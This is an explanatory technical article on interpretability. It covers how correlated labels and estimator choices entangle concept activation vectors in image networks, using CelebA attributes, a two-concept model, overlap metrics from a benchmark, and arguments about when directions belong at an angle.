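# Trade-offs when separating entangled concept directions in neural networks

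## Concept directions and why correlated concepts share them

A neural network that classifies photographs passes each image through a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called its *activation* for that image. If a layer has 512 outputs, each activation is a point in a 512-dimensional space, called the layer's *latent space*. Individual coordinates rarely match concepts that people can name, but directions often do. For example, photographs of people with mustaches tend to lie further along one direction than photographs of people without them. An analyst who has found that direction can use it to check whether a layer carries information about mustaches, or can move activations along it to see how the output changes.

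Such directions come from example images, where concepts often occur together. Most people photographed in neckties are men, and so are nearly all people with mustaches, so the direction an analyst finds for "necktie" may overlap considerably with the one for "mustache". The analyst can separate the two directions afterwards, but whether that is wise, and what is lost by doing it, depends a lot on why they overlapped.

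### From example images to a direction

The standard method comes from *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017). It finds a direction for "striped" by running pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures through the network, then training a linear classifier to tell the two groups of activations apart. In some of the paper's experiments, 30 pictures of the concept were enough. The classifier defines a flat boundary in latent space, and the *concept direction* is the vector perpendicular to it. Kim and colleagues called it a concept activation vector, or CAV, as most of the literature still does. They used it to measure, for instance, the fraction of zebra photographs for which a small step in the "striped" direction raises the network's score for "zebra".

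A *probe* is a simple classifier trained on a layer's activations to test whether a concept can be read from them. If a linear probe separates mustached from clean-shaven faces well, the layer contains information about mustaches. A direction taken from a probe's weights is a *filter direction*. The main alternative is a *pattern direction*, which is the average activation of images with the concept minus the average of those without it. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Navigating Neural Space* that the two can differ, because a classifier's weights also pick up signals unrelated to the concept if these help to separate the groups.

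*Cosine similarity* compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles (*orthogonal*) and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1) are 45 degrees apart and have a cosine similarity of about 0.71. Two concepts are *entangled* if the cosine similarity of their directions is far from zero, whether positive or negative.

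*AUROC* measures how well a direction detects its concept. Each image's score is the dot product of its activation with the direction, and the AUROC is the probability that a random image with the concept scores higher than a random image without it. Random scores would give an AUROC of 0.5 on average. Suppose two mustached faces score 3 and 1, and two faces without mustaches score 2 and 0. The mustached face scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

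Kim and colleagues noted early on that related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, often give directions that are "far from orthogonal", which they called natural and expected. When they ranked pictures of neckties by similarity to a direction for "model women", the top three all showed women in neckties.

### Forty attributes of celebrity faces

Much of the evidence on entangled directions comes from CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities. Ziwei Liu and colleagues released it with *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (2014). Each photograph has a yes-or-no label for each of 40 attributes, such as "bald" and "wearing lipstick".

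*Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2025) compares two 40-by-40 grids. One shows how strongly each pair of labels correlates in the dataset, and the other shows the cosine similarity of each pair of pattern directions in a network trained to recognise blond hair. Both grids contain the same two blocks, one of female-associated attributes such as makeup and lipstick, and one of male-associated attributes such as mustaches, goatees and neckties. Directions within a block tend to point the same way, and directions from different blocks tend to point in opposite ways, so "mustache" and "makeup" are also entangled, but with a negative cosine similarity.

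These blocks come from attributes that occur together, and some attributes almost always appear with another. *SWORDBENCH* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for editing image representations, lists another label that commonly accompanies each CelebA attribute. For comparison, the last column below gives that other label's share of all 162,770 training images.

| Attribute | Share of training images | Accompanying label | Share of the attribute's images with that label | That label's share of all training images |
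|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mustache | 4.1% | Male | 99.96% | 41.9% |
| Goatee | 6.4% | Male | 99.90% | 41.9% |
| Wearing necktie | 7.3% | Male | 99.76% | 41.9% |
| Eyeglasses | 6.5% | Male | 79.42% | 41.9% |
| Wearing lipstick | 47.0% | No beard | 99.91% | 83.4% |
| Heavy makeup | 38.4% | No beard | 99.91% | 83.4% |
| Wearing hat | 4.9% | Young | 70.66% | 77.9% |

Of the 6,642 training images with a mustache, about three lack the label "Male". Seventy per cent of hat wearers carry the label "Young", but the last column shows that 78% of everyone does, so hat wearers are somewhat older than average. One label can also almost always imply another even when the two are only modestly correlated. Only about one man in ten in the training set has a mustache, so the correlation coefficient between "Mustache" and "Male", calculated from these figures, is just 0.24.

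### What goes wrong when directions overlap

If the necktie direction is partly a mustache direction, moving a portrait's activation along it to add a necktie may also add a mustache. Erogullari and colleagues got this result with an image generator. Similarly, deleting an unwanted concept from the activations also deletes part of whatever its direction overlaps with, including information the network needs for its task.

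Entangled directions also cause problems for people who only inspect a network and never edit it. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) built a synthetic dataset of coloured, textured shapes, including one version in which only triangles could be red. When they tested which concepts a network was sensitive to in identifying striped triangles, "red" came out as important, although colour is not part of that class's definition. They attributed this to the overlap between the red and triangle directions. The network classified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set correctly, so they reasoned that it probably did not rely on redness. That is plausible, but if everything red in the dataset is a triangle, a network could treat red as extra evidence for a triangle without making any mistakes as a result. An analyst using an entangled direction can't tell whether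 the network relies on red or whether red only appears important because its direction overlaps with the triangle direction.

*Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that filter directions often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on features that predict the concept but aren't necessary to it. A good detection score therefore doesn't show that a direction represents only its intended concept. On CelebA, a "mustache" direction that mostly detected men would still score well above chance, because it would rank most of the women below the faces with mustaches.

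### A model with two concepts

A small model makes it possible to calculate how much overlap co-occurrence alone produces. Take two concepts, A and B, and let a network's activation for an image be

activation = t_A·u_A + t_B·u_B + noise

Here t_A is +1 if the image has concept A and −1 if it does not, and t_B works the same way for B. The vectors u_A and u_B are the true directions along which the network stores the two concepts. The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation 1 in every coordinate, and is independent of the labels. Each concept appears in half the images, and the correlation between the labels is ρ. With ρ = 0.6, for example, 40% of images have both concepts, 40% have neither, 10% have only A, and 10% have only B.

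Now compute the pattern direction of A. Among images with A, t_A is always +1, while t_B is +1 in 80% of cases and −1 in the other 20%, an average of 0.6. In general this average is ρ. The noise averages out. So the mean activation of images with A is u_A + ρ·u_B, and by the same argument the mean of images without A is −u_A − ρ·u_B. Subtract the second from the first, halve the result (length does not matter for a direction), and the pattern direction of A is

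u_A + ρ·u_B

Similarly, the formula for B is u_B + ρ·u_A, so each direction includes the other concept with weight ρ.

Suppose further that u_A and u_B are orthogonal and have length 1, so that the network stores the two concepts entirely separately. The dot product of the two pattern directions is then ρ + ρ = 2ρ, and each has squared length 1 + ρ². Their cosine similarity is

2ρ / (1 + ρ²)

For ρ = 0.6, the cosine is 1.2 / 1.36, or 0.88. The stored directions are at right angles, so the whole overlap comes from which images went into the averages. An analyst who saw only the cosine would naturally but wrongly conclude that the network hardly distinguishes A from B. Weaker correlations also produce a large overlap, with a cosine of 0.38 at ρ = 0.2 and 0.69 at ρ = 0.4, because each averaged direction includes part of the other concept's stored direction and both parts add to the cosine.

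Filter directions need not follow this curve. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) tested how well various methods recover known concepts. It found that the performance of probes held steady until the correlation between two concepts in the training data reached about 0.5, and got worse beyond that.

The model extends easily to real labels, which are not balanced. The share of B in A's pattern direction becomes how often B occurs with A minus how often B occurs without A. For "Mustache" (A) and "Male" (B) in CelebA, that is 99.96% minus 39.5%, or 0.60. With the two attributes swapped, it is only 0.10, since most men have no mustache. So even if the network stored the two attributes separately and with equal strength, the mustache direction would contain a lot of maleness, while the male direction would contain little mustache. The correlation coefficient of 0.24 doesn't show this asymmetry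 because it is the same for both orderings.

The same arithmetic gives the "Necktie" direction a share of 0.62 of "Male", which makes it overlap with the "Mustache" direction. If "Mustache", "Necktie" and "Male" have three orthogonal stored directions of equal length, and men in neckties are no more likely than other men to have a mustache (and likewise among women), then the "Mustache" and "Necktie" labels correlate at only 0.08 over the whole dataset. Their pattern directions still have a cosine of about 0.39, mostly because both contain so much of "Male". These figures are for an idealised network, and the cosines in a real one will differ, but they show that two concepts can share a direction through a third even when they are only weakly correlated.

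### Two sources of overlap

Concept directions can overlap because the concepts look alike, as well as because their labels co-occur. A mustache and a goatee are both patches of facial hair, so a network that detects dark, hair-like texture around the mouth will respond to either. In this case u_A and u_B themselves are not orthogonal, and their pattern directions would overlap even in a dataset where mustaches and goatees occurred independently. A necktie and a mustache do not look alike in this way, and they appear in different parts of the photograph.

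Write s for the cosine between u_A and u_B, still with length 1. The cosine between the two pattern directions then becomes

(2ρ + s·(1 + ρ²)) / (1 + ρ² + 2ρ·s)

This reduces to the earlier formula when s = 0 and to s when ρ = 0. We therefore can't tell from the cosine alone how much of the overlap comes from the network and how much from correlated labels. For example, a cosine of 0.88 could come from a network that stores the concepts separately (s = 0) and labels that correlate at 0.6, from a network that stores them in nearly the same direction (s = 0.88) and uncorrelated labels, or from any number of mixtures in between.

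Many pairs of concepts in CelebA probably have similar directions both because they co-occur and because they are inherently linked. Erogullari and colleagues give "smiling", "high cheekbones" and "mouth slightly open" as an example of concepts that co-occur and so have similar directions. But a smile also lifts the cheeks and parts the lips, so the three labels partly describe the same pixels. Nicolson and colleagues mention "blue" and "sky" as inherently linked concepts, which it would be a mistake to treat as independent.

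Their shapes dataset shows the effect of co-occurrence under controlled conditions. When every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely, the directions for "red" and "triangle" had no positive association. When triangles were the only red shapes, the two directions had a small positive cosine. When red and triangle occurred only together, their cosine was close to that of a concept with itself. Concepts that exclude each other, such as red and blue in a single shape, often had negative cosines, so the "red" direction also meant "not blue" and "not green". However, Nicolson and colleagues trained a separate network on each version of the data. Training on data where red and triangle occur only together does not push a network to represent them separately, so the rise in cosine may well reflect a change in u_A and u_B as well as a change in the labels.

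### The vectors and the network

"Disentangling representations" can mean either changing the vectors an analyst uses to describe a network, while its weights stay frozen, or changing the network itself.

In the two-concept model, changing the vectors means replacing u_A + ρ·u_B with another direction, such as u_A. The activations and the network's classifications stay the same, but the new vector changes how the analyst reads the activations and what happens if someone later adds it to them or subtracts it from them. Changing the network means retraining it so that u_A and u_B themselves move, which alters the activations and possibly the predictions. The method of Erogullari and colleagues changes the vectors, and the fine-tuning they describe applies to the concept directions rather than the network.

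An analyst's results can also change with the images used for the analysis, even when the network stays the same. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) trained a skin-cancer classifier on images with no artificial microscope-lens marks added, so it could not have learned to rely on them and their true importance was zero. They then analyzed the network using sets of images in which the correlation between the marks and melanoma increased from 0.30 to 0.94. The marks' importance, as measured by a linear probe, rose with the correlation, reaching as much as 12% of the total across all the concepts and classes tested. Scores based on concept activation vectors did not rise steadily, but they fluctuated and stayed high throughout.

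## Estimating concept directions and measuring their overlap

The cosines in the two-concept model were all between pattern directions. Training a classifier on the same activations gives different directions, and the overlap between two concepts can be much smaller or even have the opposite sign. A measured overlap therefore means little unless we know which estimator and which score were used.

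### Four estimators

Write a for an image's activation and t for its label, +1 if the image has the concept and −1 if it does not.

- *Difference of means* is the pattern direction from the previous section, h = m₊ − m₋, where m₊ and m₋ are the mean activations with and without the concept.
- *Pattern-CAV*, the estimator of Pahde and colleagues, fits the activation as a linear function of the label, a ≈ t·h + b. The least-squares solution is h = Cov(a, t) / Var(t), calculated separately for each coordinate.
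- A *linear SVM* (support vector machine) finds the weights w and offset b that minimise the average of max(0, 1 − t·(w·a + b)), plus a penalty λ·‖w‖² on long weight vectors. An image adds nothing to the average once it is far enough on the correct side of the boundary.
- *Logistic regression* minimises the average of log(1 + exp(−t·(w·a + b))), usually with the same penalty. Here every image counts, though images far on the correct side count for very little.

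The first two estimators give the same direction. Suppose a share p of the images has the concept. If the labels are 1 and 0, the covariance is p(1 − p)(m₊ − m₋) and the variance is p(1 − p), so their ratio is m₊ − m₋. Labels of +1 and −1 halve the ratio without changing its direction. A third estimator, FastCAV, subtracts the mean of all images from the mean of those with the concept, which also gives a multiple of m₊ − m₋. When Zaigrajew and colleagues ran all three, the directions had pairwise cosines above 0.99, so the three are effectively one estimator even when a comparison lists them separately.

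### Patterns and filters

A pattern direction predicts the activation from the label, while a filter direction predicts the label from the activation. Pahde and colleagues took this distinction from 2014 work on brain imaging by Stefan Haufe and colleagues.

The filter and the pattern for a concept can differ. Suppose a layer has two outputs. The first responds to mustaches and bright lighting, and the second responds only to bright lighting, which is unrelated to mustaches. The best filter is (1, −1), because subtracting the second output from the first cancels the effect of lighting. The pattern is (1, 0), because the second output is the same on average with and without a mustache. The filter detects mustaches better, but adding it to an activation to introduce a mustache also lowers the second output, as dimmer lighting would.

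Rescaling the activations also changes the two directions in opposite ways. Pahde and colleagues proved that multiplying one coordinate of the activations by 1,000 multiplies the pattern's entry for that coordinate by 1,000, but divides the entry from unpenalized logistic regression by 1,000.

Pahde and colleagues then tested both kinds of direction, patterns and filters, on images where they could insert or remove a concept, such as a timestamp on a photograph of a skin lesion or extra brightness in an X-ray of a hand. They used the change in activation when the concept appears as the true direction. Across all 13 convolutional layers of an image classifier called VGG16, and on three datasets, patterns were closer to the true direction, and filters better separated images with the concept from images without it. The result for patterns follows partly from the definition, since the true direction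 is itself a difference between activations. That difference is still the right target for steering, but they recommend filters when the aim is only to tell whether a concept is present.

Pahde and colleagues prove that noise does not bias a pattern, assuming the noise is independent of the label. Lighting may meet this assumption, but "Male" does not when the label is "Mustache", because the two are correlated. Patterns average out unrelated signals but keep correlated ones. Pahde and colleagues left disentangling correlated directions to future work.

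### One network, several cosines

In the two-concept model, with orthogonal stored directions u_A and u_B, the pattern direction of A was u_A + ρ·u_B. The simplest filter is the least-squares fit of the label to the activation. If the noise has variance ν in each coordinate, that filter points along u_A + r·u_B, where

r = νρ / (1 + ν − ρ²)

For labels that correlate at ρ = 0.6, the cosines between the directions for A and B are:

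| Noise variance ν | Cosine between filters | Cosine between patterns |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

When there is little noise, the classifier can read A directly from the activation and doesn't need B. As noise increases, B becomes useful evidence about A, so the filter includes more of B and approaches the pattern.

A penalty on long weight vectors has the same effect as noise. Ridge regression, which is least squares with such a penalty λ, gives the formula above with ν + λ in place of ν. In *Concept Activation Vectors*, Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) derived the more general result that, with equally many images in both groups, the ridge direction approaches the pattern direction as the penalty grows. An analyst can therefore move the measured overlap almost anywhere between the two columns by changing the penalty, which most people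 choose for detection accuracy.

Filters correct for the correlated labels, but they are not always the better choice, because they can also hide an overlap that is really in the network. Suppose the labels are independent (ρ = 0) and the network stores the two concepts in directions u_A and u_B, whose cosine is 0.6. The patterns are then u_A and u_B, so their cosine is also 0.6. If the noise variance is 0.8, the least-squares filters point along 3u_A − u_B and 3u_B − u_A. The dot product of these two vectors is 9(0.6) − 3 − 3 + 0.6 = 0, so the filters show no overlap.

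Each filter subtracts some of the other concept to tell the two apart, and at this noise level the subtraction happens to make the filters orthogonal. With less noise, their cosine would be negative. The network still stores A and B in overlapping directions, so an image that gains A also moves some way along u_B. Even the scores from the two orthogonal filters correlate at 0.33 across images, although the labels are uncorrelated. A low cosine between filters means that the classifiers use different weights, but the patterns can still overlap a lot.

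### Scores that summarise overlap

Forty concepts have 780 pairwise cosines. Looking at the full cosine matrix is safest, but comparing methods usually requires a single number per concept.

The *orthogonality score* of concept i is 1 minus its mean absolute cosine with all the other concepts:

O_i = 1 − mean over j ≠ i of |cos(v_i, v_j)|

A score of 1 means the direction is orthogonal to all the others. Because the score uses an average, it can hide strong overlap with a few concepts. For example, a concept that has a cosine of 0.9 with three of 39 others and 0 with the rest has a mean of 2.7/39, or 0.07, so O = 0.93. A concept with a cosine of 0.07 to each of the 39 gets the same score, although only the first has close neighbours that would cause trouble. The score also depends on which concepts are on the list. Adding 39 unrelated concepts to the first example raises O to 0.97 without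 changing the original directions.

*Maximum similarity* (MS), which Zaigrajew and colleagues use, takes the single largest cosine instead:

MS(v_c) = max over j ≠ c of v_c·v_j

where all directions have length 1. It would give 0.9 for the concept above. But the formula has no absolute value, so a concept with a cosine of −0.9 to one neighbour and 0 to the rest gets a perfect score of 0. This came up in the benchmark itself, on a dataset of birds against land and water backgrounds. Most estimators gave "land" and "water" strongly opposed directions, with a cosine of about −0.76 for difference of means on one network. Since lower is better, that would have looked like excellent separation, and Zaigrajew and colleagues reported absolute values for that dataset instead. On CelebA, where female-associated and male-associated attributes tend to point in opposite ways, MS only registers the overlaps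 within a block.

Directions that represent no concept can also score well on MS. Thirty-nine random directions in a 768-dimensional space would have an average MS of about 0.08, lower than any estimator in the benchmark achieved on CelebA.

Their other measure, *cross-concept robustness* (CCR), asks how well a direction still detects its concept after someone removes another concept's direction from the activations. For each other concept j, replace the activation h with h − (v_j·h)v_j, which deletes everything along v_j. Then compute

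CCR(v_c) = min over j ≠ c of (AUROC after removing v_j) / (AUROC before)

In the two-concept model with ρ = 0.6 and noise variance 1, the pattern direction of A detects A with an AUROC of 0.93. Removing B's pattern lowers this to 0.76, so the CCR is 0.82. With least-squares filters, for the same network and images, the AUROC falls from 0.94 to 0.84, so the CCR is 0.89.

CCR detects opposed directions as well as aligned ones, but it still depends on the cosine between them. Scoring the edited activation with v_c gives the same result as scoring the original activation with v_c − (v_c·v_j)v_j. If the two directions are orthogonal, the second term is zero and the ratio is exactly 1, however the network uses the two concepts. The orthogonal filters from the previous example would therefore get a perfect CCR even though their concepts overlap. CCR also doesn't fall to 0 when a direction becomes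 useless as a detector, because AUROC at chance is 0.5. If a direction's AUROC dropped from 0.83 to chance, its CCR would still be 0.60.

### SWORDBENCH on CelebA

*SWORDBENCH* (May 2026) compares 16 ways of computing concept directions on three pretrained image models (DINOv2, CLIP and SigLIP). Zaigrajew and colleagues keep the models frozen and use only their final representation of each image, a list of 768 numbers. For CelebA, they use "Male" as the classification task and compute directions for the other 39 attributes, each from 500 training images with the attribute and 500 random ones without it. They then measure detection and overlap on separate validation images. For the SVM and logistic regression, they try 20 penalty strengths and keep the one with the best AUROC. The benchmark also measures how steering with these directions affects the classification task, which a later section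 covers.

These are some of the DINOv2 results, averaged over the 39 concepts:

| Estimator | AUROC | MS (lower is better) | CCR (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 0.88 | 0.17 | 0.97 |
| Logistic regression | 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.93 |
| Difference of means, Pattern-CAV | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| SAE-AurA | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.62 |

Switching from difference of means to a linear SVM cuts the average MS from 0.82 to 0.17. The network and the images are the same in both cases, so most of the overlap that patterns show on CelebA depends on the choice of estimator. The two filters also differ in average MS by a factor of almost two, although they detect concepts equally well. A method for disentangling patterns, such as the orthogonality penalty in a later section, should be compared with this much easier step, at least when the analyst only wants detection. The SVM's 0.17 matters less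 for steering, because patterns can overlap heavily even when the cosine between filters is low.

The patterns also have a higher MS than the SVM on the other two models, CLIP and SigLIP. The patterns' MS is 0.77 on CLIP and 0.79 on SigLIP, close to the 0.82 on DINOv2. The SVM's MS is 0.35 and 0.32, about twice its DINOv2 value. We would expect roughly this if the overlap between patterns came mostly from labels occurring together, which is the same for all three models, and the overlap between filters depended more on how cleanly each model stores the concepts. The benchmark didn't test that explanation, and other differences between the models could produce the same numbers.

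The last row of the table shows that AUROC is a poor measure of overlap. SAE-AurA uses a sparse autoencoder to expand each activation into a much longer list of mostly zero features, then weights each feature by how well it detects the concept on its own. Its average MS of 1.00 means that practically every concept has a neighbour pointing in almost the same direction, yet its average AUROC is 0.81. This can happen, for example, if the directions share a large component along which the activations hardly vary. Such a component raises the cosine similarity, which counts every direction in latent space equally, whether or not the data vary along it. But it adds nearly the same amount to every image's score, so it hardly changes the ranking of images.

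The benchmark also leaves out the most important overlap for several attributes, such as "Mustache" and "Necktie". Neither MS nor CCR compares them with "Male", because "Male" is the task. Two attributes that both have a large "Male" component will still show up as similar to each other, but if only one attribute on the list had that component, both metrics would miss it.

### How much directions vary with the example images

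A direction calculated from a few hundred images would change if a different few hundred were used. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, studied the usual case, where an analyst has a small fixed set of images showing the concept and draws N random images for contrast. They proved, under mild assumptions, that the variance of the direction is proportional to 1/N. They found the same pattern in experiments with image, text, tabular and image-text models, using logistic regression, SVMs and difference of means. In each experiment they calculated 50 directions from fresh random samples at every value of N between 10 and 300. On the tabular data, where they compared running times, difference of means gave the most stable direction for a given amount of computation.

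More stable directions do not always make the conclusions drawn from them more stable. Kim and colleagues' score is the fraction of images for which a small step along the direction raises the output for a class. Wenkmann and Garreau found that the variance of this score often stops falling as N grows. They attribute this to images for which the step barely changes the output, so that a tiny change in the direction flips the sign of the effect. They recommend averaging the score over several runs with modest samples.

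Their 1/N law describes variation around a limit, and that limit depends on the concept images, which stay fixed. Schnoor and colleagues give the full covariance of a pattern direction when both groups are random samples:

Σ₊/n₊ + Σ₋/n₋

where Σ₊ and Σ₋ are the covariances of the activations with and without the concept, and n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of images. With only 30 concept images and similar spread in both groups, going from 300 contrast images to an unlimited supply reduces the total variance by just 9%. After that, only more pictures of the concept will help.

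Sampling noise also affects the measured overlap, and for patterns it pulls the cosine towards zero. In a 768-dimensional version of the two-concept model with ρ = 0.6 and noise variance 1, the true cosine between the patterns is 0.88. If each direction is estimated from its own separate images, the estimated patterns have a cosine of about 0.56 with 500 images in each group and only about 0.09 with 30. An analyst with few images could easily mistake noise for disentanglement. Real activations vary mostly along a limited number of directions, so the effect should be weaker in practice, and the patterns in *SWORDBENCH* stabilised at around 300 images per group. The filters' MS instead kept falling as the sample grew, possibly beyond 500, so the SVM's 0.17 partly reflects the sample size at which Zaigrajew and colleagues stopped.

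The choice of contrast images can matter more than their number. Schnoor and colleagues call this choice "rather arbitrary" and warn that a direction can depend strongly on it. With random contrast images, the "Mustache" pattern has the "Male" share of 0.60 calculated in the previous section. If the contrast images are all clean-shaven men, that share drops almost to zero. Zaigrajew and colleagues had to select contrast images in a similar way for the bird dataset, because random ones gave them "background" directions that followed the species of bird. For CelebA they used random contrast images, so their patterns include whatever tends to accompany each attribute.

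### Older scores for disentangled representations

Researchers who trained networks to store one factor per coordinate developed metrics for how well this worked before concept directions became popular. The best known is DCI, which stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. To apply it here, we can treat each image's scores along the 40 concept directions as a list of 40 numbers, train a predictor for each label from that list, and record how much each predictor relies on each score. A score is disentangled if only one label's predictor relies on it. To calculate its disentanglement, we divide the entropy of its importance across the labels by the largest possible entropy and subtract the result from 1. Completeness measures whether each predictor relies on only one score, and informativeness measures how accurate the predictors are.

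DCI needs labels for every factor and a predictor whose reliance on each input can be measured. Like O, it penalizes entanglement only lightly. A score that matters equally to two of 40 labels and to no others still has a disentanglement of 0.81. DCI is also less reliable when labels are correlated, since a predictor for "Mustache" can use the "Goatee" score just because the two often occur together.

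Concept impurity scores are meant to correct for this by measuring how well one label already predicts another. Since most men in CelebA have no mustache, the "Mustache" label predicts "Male" with an AUROC of only 0.55. If the scores along a mustache direction predict "Male" with an AUROC of 0.90, the excess of 0.35 counts as impurity because the scores contain more information about gender than the label does. Some excess is probably unavoidable, because a graded score can reflect faint stubble that the yes-or-no label doesn't record.

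Impurity scores would detect the problem with the orthogonal filters above, whose scores correlate even though their labels do not, while MS and CCR would miss it. Like DCI, though, impurity scores need labels for all the concepts involved and miss any unlabelled ones. Both measures also evaluate only the scores that a direction produces, so they can't predict what will happen when the direction is added to an activation. For example, both would rate the filter (1, −1) from the lighting example as perfectly pure.

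## Deciding whether two concepts should be orthogonal

An analyst can make almost any set of concept directions orthogonal, since a latent space with 512 dimensions has room for 40 vectors at right angles. The new vectors may describe the network better or worse than the old ones, depending on the pair. Erogullari and colleagues push all pairs towards orthogonality by default, but selected pairs can be weighted more or less heavily in the loss. There are good arguments for that default, but it is a mistake for some pairs.

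### Separate control

The practical reason to make two concept directions orthogonal is that someone can then change one concept at a time. Suppose someone adds c times a unit-length necktie direction to an activation, then scores the result by its dot product with a unit-length mustache direction. The mustache score rises by c times the cosine between the two directions. If the cosine is 0.4, each unit of necktie adds 0.4 to the mustache score, and if it is zero, the necktie adds nothing.

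Overlap between concept directions also makes explanations harder to interpret. Erogullari and colleagues used heatmaps to trace concept scores back to the pixels that produced them. With ordinary pattern directions, the necktie region of a photograph counted against the "blond hair" score, and the hair counted against the "necktie" score. This negative relevance shrank substantially after they orthogonalized the directions, and the heatmaps still highlighted the right regions.

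If the mustache and necktie directions are orthogonal, adding the necktie direction doesn't change the mustache score that the analyst calculates. But the network's later layers don't use the analyst's mustache direction, so they may still respond to the added necktie as if it were partly a mustache.

### Compositional generalization

A more ambitious argument is that networks themselves need orthogonal directions for *compositional generalization*, the ability to handle familiar concepts in combinations missing from the training data, such as a mustache on a woman. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) proves that under certain conditions a model can generalize this way only if it stores the concepts linearly and in orthogonal directions.

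Take k yes-or-no concepts, which give 2^k combinations, and a fixed encoder that assigns one activation to each combination. Someone trains a linear classifier for each concept on some of the combinations. The theorem assumes the following:

- The classifiers learn by gradient descent on the logistic loss.
- The training set can be any 2^(k−1) + 1 combinations, which is just over half. Alternatively, it can be any k + 1 combinations made up of one starting combination and k others that each differ from it in one concept.
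- Whichever allowed training set they get, the classifiers are right about every combination, including the unseen ones (*transferability*).
- Whichever allowed training set they get, they assign the same probabilities to every input (*stability*).

Each activation is therefore a sum of one vector per concept, and the shift from changing one concept is orthogonal to the shift from changing any other. In the same setting, these two properties are also sufficient for compositional generalization.

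An example with two concepts, A and B, shows why overlap causes trouble. The activation for "neither" is at the origin, and A and B shift it by unit vectors d_A and d_B, which have a cosine of 0.5. The training set can be any three of the four combinations. Gradient descent converges to the boundary with the widest margin between the two groups. If A's classifier trains on "neither", "A alone" and "B alone", its weight vector is 30° away from d_A. If it trains on "neither", "A alone" and "both", its weight vector points along d_A, and the missing combination, "B alone", lands on the boundary. With any larger cosine, the classifier would get that combination wrong. If d_A and d_B are orthogonal, both training sets give the same classifier, which classifies all four combinations correctly.

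The theorem assumes that every combination of concept values exists and that retraining on different combinations doesn't change any probability, which Uselis and colleagues call an idealization. It also doesn't restrict the angle between different values of a single concept, such as red and blue.

Real models only partly have the structure the theorem requires. Uselis and colleagues tested the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families on image collections that systematically vary properties such as shape, size and position. They estimated a vector for each value of a concept by averaging activations over all combinations that include that value, so correlated labels could not create overlap. Sums of these vectors explained roughly 40% to 60% of the variance in the activations, compared with 12% to 42% for a random baseline. Directions for different concepts had an average cosine of 0.09 to 0.12, versus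 0.32 in an untrained network.

Models whose activations fit such a sum better were also more accurate on unseen combinations. That comparison used how well the activations fit, not the cosines, so it isn't direct evidence for orthogonality. It is also a correlation across models, so it can't show what caused the higher accuracy.

Even if this result held perfectly, it would not be a reason to change the analyst's vectors. If a network represents mustaches and neckties along non-orthogonal directions, giving the analyst orthogonal vectors won't help the network generalize.

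### Concepts that belong at an angle

A goatee is a kind of beard, so a face can't gain a goatee without gaining facial hair. Suppose the goatee direction is the beard direction plus an equally long orthogonal part. The cosine between "goatee" and "beard" is then 0.71. Making the goatee direction orthogonal to "beard" would leave only the extra part, which distinguishes goatees from other beards. Adding that part to the activation of a clean-shaven face would leave out the beard component that a goatee requires.

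*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) proves that a hierarchy of concepts constrains the geometry of their representations, and tests this on more than 900 concepts in language models. For example, the difference between the "mammal" and "animal" vectors is nearly orthogonal to "animal" (*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, 2026). The "mammal" vector therefore includes the "animal" vector and is not orthogonal to it. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) attributes hierarchical structure to which words appear near each other in text, and argues that this structure doesn't require exactly orthogonal directions.

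Networks may also overlap their features because they have more features than dimensions, which is called *superposition*. Erogullari and colleagues reason that a layer can fit orthogonal directions if it has many more dimensions than there are concepts. This condition holds for the 40 labelled attributes, but the network may also store many unlabelled features in the same space.

When a network has fewer dimensions than features, overlap between related features can be useful. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, 2026) trained autoencoders, which compress an input into a short list of numbers and then reconstruct it. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a stretch of Wikipedia text. To reconstruct one word, the network adds up contributions from all the words present, each weighted by the dot product between that word's direction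 and the direction of the word being reconstructed.

Earlier work mostly treated the contributions of other words as noise for the network to filter out. Prieto and colleagues found that these contributions help when words tend to occur together, so "December" contributes to the reconstruction of "Christmas". The network could hardly reconstruct "Beatles" when it was the only word in the input, but the surrounding words improved the reconstruction of "Beatles" in 81% of the samples that contained it. This overlap between the directions for related words was most prominent when the network had few dimensions or when training penalized large weights. In a toy version, a network with 12 dimensions stored all 12 features orthogonally.

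These experiments used small text models, so they show that training can produce helpful overlap, but not that a face classifier has it. Image classifiers provide some related evidence. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reports that classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, develop similar overlaps because the same pairs of categories are hard for them to tell apart. Each photograph belongs to only one category, so co-occurring labels can't explain these overlaps.

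*Spectral Superposition* (2026) uses the term *structural interference* for overlap that a model creates because concepts are related. In its example, the three features of a hand game share one subspace, the two features of a coin share another, and the two groups are orthogonal. Orthogonalizing all five features would hide the relationships within each group.

### Orthogonal in which coordinates?

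Cosines also depend on the coordinates a network uses for its activations. The directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal. If we multiply the layer's first output by 3 and divide the next layer's weights on that output by 3, the network computes the same function, but the directions become (3, 1) and (3, −1), which have a cosine of 0.8. Networks like VGG16 allow this rescaling, so training could have produced either version.

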